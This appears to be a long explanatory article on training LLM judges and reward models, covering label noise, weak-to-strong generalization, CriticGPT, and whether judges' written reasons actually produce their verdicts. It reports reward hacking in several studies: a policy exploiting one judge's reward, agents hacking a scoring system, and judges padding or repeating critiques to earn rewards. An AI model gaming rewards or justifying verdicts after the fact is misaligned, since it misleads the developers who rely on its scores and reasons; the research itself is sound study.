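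Now suppose the raters ignore length but make random mistakes on 20 of every 100 pairs. The perfect judge matches about 80 labels. The length rule matches about 68: in 64 pairs the rule and the label are both right, and in 4 both are wrong. The average rewards are 0.60 and 0.36, so training favors the perfect judge, which is more accurate than the raters. These labels train a better judge than the first set did, despite containing more mistakes (20 against 15).

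The same arithmetic works for any judge. If a judge is right on a share a of the pairs, and the labels are wrong at random on a share e, then:

share of labels matched = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The judge's match with the labels rises with its real accuracy, a, whenever the share of wrong labels, e, is below one half. When 20% of labels are wrong, each extra point of real accuracy adds 0.6 points to the match. At 40% it adds 0.2, and at 50% it adds nothing. Random mistakes weaken the reward for being right, so the judge needs more pairs to learn the same thing, but the most accurate judge still gets the highest average reward as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

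Systematic rater errors can change which judge matches the most labels. If the raters wrongly prefer the longer answer in k of the 20 pairs where length misleads, the length rule matches 80 + k labels and the perfect judge matches 100 − k. The perfect judge leads only when k is below 10, meaning the raters are right on more than half of those pairs. Overall label quality therefore gives a developer little indication of which judge will lead.

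Hiring more raters reduces random errors but doesn't correct a shared preference for longer answers. If three raters each slip at random on 20% of pairs, their majority is wrong on about 10%. But if each rater independently picks the longer answer in three-quarters of the misleading pairs, the majority picks it in 84% of them (about 17 of the 20), so pooling makes those labels worse. Repeated votes also don't correct a judge with a fixed bias.

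Real preference data contains both kinds of mistake. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the labels in such datasets may be wrong, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors follow a pattern.

### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Several recent experiments corrupt labels on purpose to see what a model learns from them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained scalar reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between AI answers, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. With 10% of pairs swapped, the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model fell by 0.9 points. It stayed above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%, roughly as the formula predicts.

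Some of the damage from wrong labels didn't show up in accuracy. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers had already halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a larger model with 2 billion parameters. The correlation between length and score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. Labels swapped half the time carry no information about length or anything else, so the preference for length presumably came from the model or the training procedure. A model seems to default to scoring by length when the labels give it nothing better to learn.

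Wu then swapped 30% of the pairs, chosen by how clear the preference was. Swapping the clearest preferences changed the model's choice on 23% of pairs. Swapping the closest calls changed it on 40%, almost as many as swapping 50% of all pairs at random (44%). The result for close calls matters because hurried raters are most likely to get those wrong. Swapping all of them also trains the model consistently toward the wrong answer on one kind of pair.

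The closest match to the 100-pair example is in *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026). They used direct preference optimization to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on the same human choices. They flipped labels at random in one version and according to length in the other, so that shorter answers won more often than they should.

When the flips depended on length and affected at least 20% of labels, a training method designed to withstand unreliable labels did worse than the ordinary one. The performance of Cho and colleagues' method declined more gradually. Their method gives less weight to pairs whose preference would weaken sharply after a small adverse change to the policy, and pairs with flipped labels were more likely to be among these. These results concern the preferences implicit in a policy, and a reasoning judge might resist the bias better.

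Random mistakes also hurt training. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels used to train a 7B model, its length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark was 25.1%, compared with 32.1% for the same method on the original labels. The formula identifies the judge that scores highest on average, but a real training run uses a limited number of pairs.

Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8B Llama model on people's numerical ratings instead of their choices. When the researchers shifted the ratings consistently, as if raters were too generous or too strict, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, against 84.3% without the shift. A rater who gives everything an extra point still ranks the answers in the same order. When half the ratings were arbitrary, accuracy fell to 75.7%. That is still far better than guessing, because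 arbitrary labels are sometimes right by luck, while swapped labels always reverse the original choice.

Only one of these experiments used a judge that writes. *PaTaRM* (2025) compares a scalar model with a generative one that evaluates answers against criteria, some of which it writes itself. With 10% to 20% of labels flipped at random, the generative judge's best RewardBench score was higher than with clean labels. The researchers suggest that a little noise disrupts superficial patterns and makes the judge reason, but a best score reached at some point during training is weak evidence for this. With half the labels flipped, the scalar model fell to chance, while the generative judge remained far more accurate. Labels with that much noise carry no information about which answer is better, so the judge's remaining skill must have come from before this training.

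This is encouraging for reasoning judges that learn from careless raters, but no one has shown that it holds when raters make systematic mistakes. A judge may ignore contradictory labels because it can't fit them, yet easily learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for lists.

Many quick ratings seem arbitrary. Wu asked 50 people online to choose between two AI answers and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. Their choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The missed swaps suggest that people held many of their choices loosely, though this doesn't prove that the choices were wrong, because the experimenter made the swaps and the page no longer showed the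 two answers side by side. Loosely held choices may be nearly random, and training can average out random errors, but raters without a firm opinion are also easily swayed by an answer's length.

### Model critics and paid reviewers

OpenAI reported one of the best-known cases of a model outdoing the people who trained it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and recorded what each bug was. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and a reward model trained on such rankings supplied the reward for CriticGPT.

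For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to criticize caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On code with errors that a model had made naturally, contractors preferred the model-written critique to the human one 63% of the time.

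A review took 50 minutes, so haste can't be the main reason the reviewers did worse. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that the reviewers wrote fewer comments, followed by some not knowing the relevant libraries, and then by some bugs being hard to find.

But the contractors knew more when they ranked critiques to train the critic than when they wrote their own to compare with its critiques. They had inserted the bugs, so they could see at once which critiques had found them. When the researchers left out the inserted bugs and trained only on rankings of critiques of ordinary code, the critics did far worse, and the contractors' rankings agreed less with one another. The study is good evidence that a model can beat people's unaided work, but weaker evidence that a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, since the method worked by making the labels better.

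The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated a "flawless" answer similarly badly only 6% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique could have swayed the reviewer. Even so, some quick ratings had evidently missed real faults.

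The critics also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. A person working with the critic can discard the false claims, and such teams invented fewer bugs than the critic alone. A judge that supplies a reward during training has no person to check its claims, so an invented bug can lead it to prefer the worse answer.

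### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had studied the question more generally at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

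performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 68% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 8 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 40%.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task most like judging, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

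Training too long was part of the problem. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once, as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the ChatGPT data, but finding that peak requires the correct labels. An extra stage of training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 points, and the two together brought the recovered share of the gap to 30–40%.

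Burns and colleagues also tested whether the kind of mistake matters. For a set of science questions, they built a teacher that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and the student barely improved on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to reach the same accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels. In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and students learned these mistakes much faster than they learned a small model's natural ones.

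Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes, but the researchers warn that a powerful judge might still copy the mistakes of careless human raters. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and future ones may predict human mistakes very well. A judge that could predict exactly when a hurried rater would wrongly pick the longer answer would match all 100 labels in the example, so it would score higher in training than the other two judges.

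The ChatGPT result is also limited because the "correct" labels for that task were themselves human choices. A student that beat its small teacher had become better at predicting those choices, but this doesn't show whether it judged answers better than people do.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. In the 100-pair example, the perfect judge disagrees with 15 of the hurried raters' labels and is right on 15 more pairs than they are. The length rule disagrees with 5 labels and is right on 5 fewer pairs. Disagreeing with the teacher therefore helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher where they differ, and the theorem's assumptions have to guarantee that. The paper also advises against excessive training on weak labels,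 as the ChatGPT results had suggested.

Another approach trains models without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere fine-tuned models on labels the models had generated themselves, using an algorithm that searches for a mutually consistent set of labels. On checking math solutions, judging whether answers are true, and choosing between chat answers, this matched training on verified labels and beat training on crowd workers' labels. If that holds up, the models already contained much of the information needed to judge answers, and training on the crowd's labels limited how well they used it. But labels can also be consistent because they share a bias, such as always preferring lists.

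In 2026, Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to its own models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap when a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 4-billion-parameter one. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked for five more days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97% on a chat dataset. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Anthropic says made reward hacking worse. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished when Anthropic moved to a production model. The 97% is therefore better evidence about that dataset and its scoring system than about judges in general.

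### What a test set needs

Testing a judge on new human preference labels can't show whether it is more accurate than its raters, because the labels contain the raters' mistakes. The table uses the earlier 100 pairs and adds a second quick rater of the same kind as the first. It shows how many choices would match the truly better answer and how many would match the first rater's labels.

| Who chooses | Better answer | Labels from raters swayed by length | Labels with random slips |
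|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always picks the longer answer | 80 | 95 | 68 |
| Judge that always finds the better answer | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Second quick rater | 85 if swayed by length, 80 if slipping at random | 92.5 | 68 |

Under the length pattern, the worst judge gets the highest score. It even predicts the first rater better than a second rater does, so a developer might call it better than human. With random slips, the perfect judge also beats the second rater, this time because its judgments are correct. Either kind of judge can therefore agree with people more than people agree with each other, and the developer can't tell from the score which kind they have.

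This may be why very different judges get similar scores on human preference tests. On the preference half of PPE, Whitehouse and colleagues report scores within 2 points of one another for the 70B J1, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and a 27B scalar model, with the scalar model narrowly first. On the half with correct answers, the scalar model comes last, almost 10 points behind DeepSeek-R1. The same problem affects *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), in which a reward model trained without human labels scored 71.3% to 75.4% on a collection of moral judgments, close to a model trained on people's labels. If the model trained without labels had a better sense of right and wrong than the people who supplied the judgments, it would have lost points for disagreeing with them.

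To show that a judge is more accurate than its raters, a test set needs right answers that don't depend on quick opinion. These can come from unit tests, known solutions, deliberately planted flaws or many hours of expert checking. The set also needs enough pairs that raters get wrong, because the length rule and the perfect judge both score 100% on the 80 easy pairs. The misleading feature should sometimes belong to the right answer and sometimes to the wrong one. If the wrong answer were always longer, a judge could get full marks by picking the shorter one.

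RM-Bench meets these conditions for length and formatting, and JudgeBench has hard questions with checked answers. A high score on either shows that a judge is often right. To show that it is right more often than its raters, researchers also need quick raters' choices on the same pairs, since a model may misjudge a pair that a person gets right. Such a comparison exists for OpenAI's inserted bugs and for the legal documents that practicing lawyers compared, although the better legal documents also tended to be longer.

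The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the errors that models make naturally. A judge could therefore beat reviewers at finding inserted bugs but have less of an advantage, or none, at finding natural errors.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Tests of this kind exist mainly for math, code and factual questions. Developers also use judges for advice, essays and letters, where nobody can run a test. They can train a judge on pairs with known answers and hope that its skill carries over to these tasks.

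A judge that has learned to look for mistakes before it chooses can plausibly find some in open-ended answers too, because many of them contain claims it can check. Examples include the opening times and distances in a travel plan, or the dates and causes in an essay on the French Revolution. CriticGPT learned from code but also found faults in "flawless" answers, most of which weren't about code.

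J1 was trained only on math and chat pairs, so its results by subject give a rough idea of how well its judging skill transfers to other subjects. The table shows the 70B version's accuracy on the five parts of PPE's correctness half.

| Subject | Before training | J1 70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 73.1 | 86.0 | 12.9 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.1 | 79.0 | 6.9 |
| Short programs | 59.6 | 66.0 | 6.4 |
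| Following precise instructions | 62.3 | 67.3 | 5.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 61.2 | 65.9 | 4.7 |

J1 gained about twice as much on math as on any other subject, but it also improved on programming and science, which its math problems did not cover. General training in reasoning can have a similar effect. A 70B Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, but not to judge, scored 5.4 points higher than the original Llama on the correctness half of PPE, though slightly lower on JudgeBench (46.0% against 48.6%).

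All of these subjects still have right answers, so the results show that gains carry over from one checkable task to another. On the preference half of PPE, J1 hardly improved, and the Llama model that imitated R1 gained only 0.2 points. These results don't settle whether anything carried over to open-ended questions, because the labels record people's choices. A judge that had learned nothing about such questions would gain little on these labels, but a judge that had learned to disagree with people for good reasons would also gain little, or even lose ground.

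A judge trained on pairs whose answers can be checked may learn to reason well about math but still give plausible, flawed reasons when it judges a letter. In math, a judge that reaches the right result has usually reasoned correctly, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% to 44% of several judges' correct preference verdicts came with flawed critiques.

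Training on easy problems doesn't always help with much harder ones, even within one subject. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well at all levels of difficulty, so the outcome depends on the subject.

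A judge with stronger reasoning can be worse at judging everyday answers. Chen and colleagues trained one 7B judge from a model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and another from an ordinary chat model. The reasoning version scored higher on RM-Bench (72.4 to 70.2) but much lower on the everyday scenarios of RMB (55.1 to 66.4). The chat version had also been trained to imitate analyses by stronger judges, so the gap on RMB can't be attributed entirely to the starting model. RMB's labels also record preferences, so some of the gap may come from the reasoning judge's preferences differing from people's.

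Carry-over from math problems is hardest to imagine where an answer contains nothing to check. Two condolence letters may both be free of errors, so the judge has to know what comforts a grieving person to choose between them. Math problems can teach it to read closely, but they contain no information about grief. The judge could have learned about grief from the letters, memoirs and conversations in its pre-training text, and it might then do better than a rater who glances at both letters and picks the longer.

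Researchers could test this directly by training a judge only on pairs with known answers, then giving the judge and quick raters the same pairs of open-ended answers and comparing their choices with the verdicts of experts who had examined those answers for hours. OpenAI's check of the "flawless" answers came close, but the reviewers had read the critic's objections before they gave their own verdict. Experts may still disagree after hours of study. If careful readers split evenly over the two letters, neither letter is better, so the judge can't be more accurate than a hurried rater.

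## Do the written reasons produce the verdict, or justify it?

When two answers contain little that anyone can check, a judge's written reasons are the most obvious evidence of how it chose. But a judge can give a bad reason for a correct verdict, and it may produce a good reason only after it has chosen. Several teams have measured how well judges' reasons match the ones people give, but testing whether the reasons led to the verdict takes a different kind of experiment.

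*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict with a bad reason. A user writes, "My presentation went terribly. I froze up in front of everyone." Answer A sympathizes and then gives three bullet points of advice. Answer B describes the fear as a response involving the brain's amygdala and recommends practice and exposure therapy. The judge correctly picks A, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan. According to the reference explanation, A is better because it shows empathy, while B is clinical. The judge still gets full marks for label accuracy, even though the same reasoning would pick a cold answer with bullet points over a kind one without them.

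### Right by luck

A judge that picks one of two answers at random is right half of the time. Suppose a judge finds the real difference between the answers in 50 of 100 pairs and guesses in the rest. It is right on about 75 pairs, and 25 of those verdicts, or one in three, are lucky. If a judge's only mistakes come from guessing, its accuracy a determines the lucky share:

lucky share of correct verdicts = (1 − a) / a

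That is 54% for a judge with 65% accuracy and 11% for one with 90%.

A math solver is much less likely than a judge to be right by luck. If a model solves half of a set of problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and guesses on the others, guessing adds about one right answer per 2,000 problems, so nearly every right answer comes from a real solution. Rewarding only the result therefore constrains a math solver's reasoning far more than a judge's.

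In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared math problems with pairwise preference judgments. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check models' solutions to 500 competition math problems against reference solutions, and judges' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs against annotators' written comments. Models very rarely reached a right math answer through invalid reasoning. In the pairwise task, the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (grading itself), 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B RM-R1 judge.

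In one example, the judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and picks A for its structure. The annotator also preferred A, but because B blamed the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness, which the annotator counted as an error.

Teams that train models on math often guard against lucky guesses by removing true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or by rewriting them so that the model has to fill in the answer. Developers can't do the same with pairwise judging, because choosing between two answers is the task.

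### How many of people's reasons a judge finds

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, measured in more detail whether judges give the same reasons as people. It used 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, divided equally among code, science and math, general conversation, and languages other than English. Three annotators had commented on each pair. GPT-5 split the comments into single points, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

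A judge then has to list its reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict, and the test limits every judge to the same number, such as five. Another language model scores how fully each reason covers each human point, from 0 if the point is missing or too vague to locate the problem, up to 1. Each reason can count toward only one human point. Otherwise a judge could write "A ignores several instructions" and collect credit for every instruction that A ignored. The researchers call the result rationale consistency:

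rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (total match score / number of human points)

In one pair, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips", with a message about playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred answer B. They said that answer A left out the name Tips, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance.

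Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, picked B. o3-mini wrote that B stated its ads were under 100 characters, used emoji and labeled each option clearly. This explanation matched none of the four points. o3 matched three of them: A's ads were too long, A never mentioned Tips, and B had dropped the idea of playing in advance. But "count limit 100" in the request is ambiguous, and a judge that took it to mean 100 words would lose a point for a reasonable interpretation.

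In a comparison of 19 models, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy, with much less consistent rationales. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points humans made.

That 40% is hard to interpret by itself. The human list combines what three people noticed, and another person asked for five reasons would probably miss some of it too. GPT-5 was also told to keep only criticisms that could improve an answer, so a judge that correctly praises B's warmth gets no credit for it. The score is more useful for comparing judges. Scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a weaker Qwen model, and the models ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing pairs with comments from different annotators.

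Binghai Wang and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. AI safety researchers normally use the term for a model that appears to share its trainers' goals during training while pursuing other goals, often so that training won't change it. A judge that attributes a good ad's quality to its emoji has learned a shortcut, and nothing in the study suggests that it conceals anything on purpose.

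### Equal accuracy, different reasons

Lai and colleagues use a stricter yes-or-no test. For each pair, Gemini 3 Pro reads a reference explanation, picks out the factors that decided the outcome, and checks whether the judge explicitly named them. If the reference points to a calculation error and the judge complains about tone, the reasons don't match. A vague remark such as "A is more detailed" doesn't match either. This gives a measure called spurious correctness:

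spurious correctness = correct verdicts with reasons that don't match / all correct verdicts

The researchers began with two judges that looked interchangeable, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B is the 32B version of Reward Reasoning Model, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model with no special training as a judge. The table gives percentages.

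| Test set | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Luck alone doesn't explain RRM-32B's figures. A judge that either found the real reason or guessed, with the same 74.7% accuracy on HelpSteer3, would have a lucky share of 34%, while RRM-32B's is 59%. On RewardBench 2, the shares would be 13% for that judge and 37% for RRM-32B. RRM-32B may often reach the right verdict through surface features that tend to go with better answers. It may also sometimes choose for a good reason and then write down a poor one, and this measure can't distinguish the two.

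Lai and colleagues also compared thinking and non-thinking versions of several models. The table shows spurious correctness first without thinking, then with it.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5 → 11.7 | 10.3 → 3.4 | 19.6 → 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 → 12.5 | 9.4 → 5.1 | 14.5 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 → 34.9 | 27.4 → 19.3 | 44.8 → 33.7 |
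| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 29.5 | 13.9 → 18.9 | 24.0 → 26.2 |

They conclude that thinking markedly reduces spurious correctness. It did for the first three models, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's figure on all three test sets. The thinking and non-thinking versions of GPT-5 and Qwen are also separately released models, so they may differ in other ways too.

Accuracy alone would have given a different impression of the effect of thinking. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 1.5 points with thinking while its reasons improved, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose by 1.6 points while its reasons got worse.

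The two RM-R1 judges with 32 billion parameters also differ in spurious correctness on HelpSteer3. The rate was 32.9% for the judge that had imitated analyses by Claude and o3, and 50.7% for the judge that started from a DeepSeek-distilled model and learned only from verdicts. Imitating a stronger judge's justifications may teach a judge to notice what matters, or only to write the kind of explanation a strong model would write. The starting models also differ, so the gap may not come from imitation at all.

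### Rewarding the reasons

If rewarding verdicts barely constrains the reasons, developers can reward the reasons as well. All three teams give no extra reward for good reasons when the verdict is wrong, but their rewards differ when the verdict is right. Lai and colleagues give 1 if the reasons match the reference and 0 if they don't. Zongqi Wang and colleagues give 1 for the verdict, plus a bonus if the judge's main points overlap enough with the annotators'.

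Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict's reward, which is 1 or 0, by a score for the list of reasons. The score is average precision, which measures both how many human points the judge finds and how near the top of its list they are. Suppose the annotators made four points, and a judge lists five reasons, of which numbers 1, 3 and 4 match. At each match, the calculation takes the share of reasons so far that have matched:

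(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.60

If the same three matches came third, fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. The judge therefore gets a higher score by naming the decisive flaw first.

The table shows how training changed the share of human points that their judge recovered.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome-only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
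| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse, even though it earned almost the same verdict reward during training as a judge that was also trained on its reasons. The researchers' explanation is that checking evidence takes effort and earns no extra reward, so the judge relies on easier cues instead. Rewarding the reasons helped a lot on HelpSteer3, where the training data came from, but the improvement on creative writing was only 1.4 points over the untrained model.

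DeepSeek-R1 also labeled the flaws in each reason. Before training, about 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. Outcome-only training raised this to 62%, while rewarding the reasons reduced it to nearly zero. Binghai Wang and colleagues think the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it. The pattern fits that explanation, but a judge could also compare both answers and write down only half of the comparison.

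Rewarding reasons also improved accuracy. The 30B judge trained this way scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% with outcome-only training. A 14B judge gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench. Both test sets have checked answers, so the judges had learned more than how to write like HelpSteer3 annotators. This is some of the best evidence that better analysis can lead to better verdicts, although the training may also have taught the judges more about what to look for without making their verdicts depend on the reasons they wrote.

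When the researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own analysis. A judge that writes a sound analysis won't necessarily base its verdict on it, and here only the reward for the verdict kept the two consistent.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters on cleaned Skywork pairs, code and math pairs, and HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to use for grading every judgment during training, so they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, except for the last column, which gives the average score on eight other tests of a policy trained with each judge.

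| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right verdict with matching reasons | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

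Outcome-only training raised the 14B judge's accuracy by 1.4 points and its spurious correctness by 6.9 points. The judge reached the right verdict slightly more often, but less often for the matching reason. Spurious correctness also rose by about 9 points on each of the other two test sets. For the 8B judge, the change in spurious correctness ranged from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 2.2, so outcome-only training doesn't always damage the reasons this much.

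A judge can also exploit a reward for its written reasons. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for the share of human-written points it found, it learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark scores fell. They switched to a measure that also penalizes critiques that match no human point. After long training, the judge began repeating the same critique, so they had to instruct the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition.

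Few datasets include comments from annotators, so a second model learned to predict the reward for reasons on pairs that have only labels. It had to keep learning alongside the judge, because its predictions grew less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Rewarding reasons on the pairs with comments and only verdicts on the rest worked worse than outcome-only training.

With both parts of the method, their 7B judge improved on all seven test sets. The published overall score is 64.8%, compared with 61.6% without the reward for reasons, but the seven published scores average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to 2 points than 3. The judge also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

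### What the policies learned

A judge's reasons matter more to a developer if they affect the model the judge is used to train. Lai and colleagues tested this by training a policy model, Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed one from another 10B model and gave +1 if the policy's was better and −1 if not. The policy's answer also received −1 if it was longer than the fixed one by more than a set limit, which ranged from 40% to 60% depending on length.

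The reward rose steadily with either RRM-32B or the untrained Qwen3-14B as the judge. But the policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, which means the policy was hacking RRM-32B's reward. The two judges had almost the same label accuracy, so that measure did not predict the hacking.

Bad reasons may not have caused the collapse, because the judges also differ in size, training and underlying model. The comparisons in the table above are better controlled, because the three judges in each set started from the same model. Compared with the untrained judge, the judge trained only on outcomes produced a slightly worse policy at 8B and a slightly better one at 14B. Rewarding reasons produced the best policy at both sizes, 2.1 and 2.3 points ahead of outcome-only training.

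Most of the improvement was in conversation. On WildBench, a test of everyday requests, the policy scored 72.8 before training, 88.1 with the outcome-only 14B judge and 92.6 with the 14B judge trained on reasons. On a 2025 math competition set, the corresponding scores were 67.6, 64.8 and 67.2, so the judge trained on reasons mostly preserved the policy's math performance. But on MultiChallenge, another conversational test, the policy did better with the untrained 14B judge (58.6) than with the one trained on reasons (55.7).

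The researchers then asked which measure of a judge predicts the quality of the policy it trains, using the six judges in the table and RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, the policy's average score had a correlation of 0.37 with the judge's label accuracy and 0.95 with the share of pairs where the judge had both the right verdict and matching reasons.

Much of the difference between 0.95 and 0.37 is due to one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation calculated from the other six judges' published scores is about 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for accuracy. The combined measure still does better, and it successfully flags RRM-32B, which is useful to a developer. But the six remaining judges are three versions each of two models, too few to separate the two measures reliably.

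Other evidence points in the same direction. Binghai Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each of their 30B judges and compared each policy's answers with another model's. On creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 69% with the judge trained on reasons and 62% with the outcome-only judge. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, a difference within the margin of error. Zongqi Wang and colleagues had four language models compare the policies that their two 7B judges produced. The policy from the judge trained on reasons won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Its lead ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator to about 5 with Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

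### Who wrote the reference reasons

All of these measures depend on which reasons the researchers treat as right. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of three annotators into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and the preference half of PPE have no such comments, so Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the label and had it explain why the preferred answer was better.

The instructions require Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation that supports the label. When the answers don't differ materially, it must explain how tone, brevity or formatting justifies the choice. In RewardBench 2, Gemini can often find an error to point to. But if a hurried person picked an answer in PPE for its length, the reference explanation is a justification written after the fact, and a judge gets credit for writing the same justification. Lai and colleagues also used references like these in training,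 because most of their pairs had only labels.

Gemini 3 Pro also has an advantage as a test-taker because it wrote the references and graded the matches. It had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on HelpSteer3 (5.6%), RewardBench 2 (1.7%) and PPE (1.6%). Familiarity doesn't fully explain low scores, since GPT-5 with thinking had only 3.4% on RewardBench 2 and 6.9% on PPE. But the absolute figures vary with the grading method. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12.4% spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 under Lai and colleagues' method, while Zongqi Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26.1% of its correct verdicts on pairs from the same collection.

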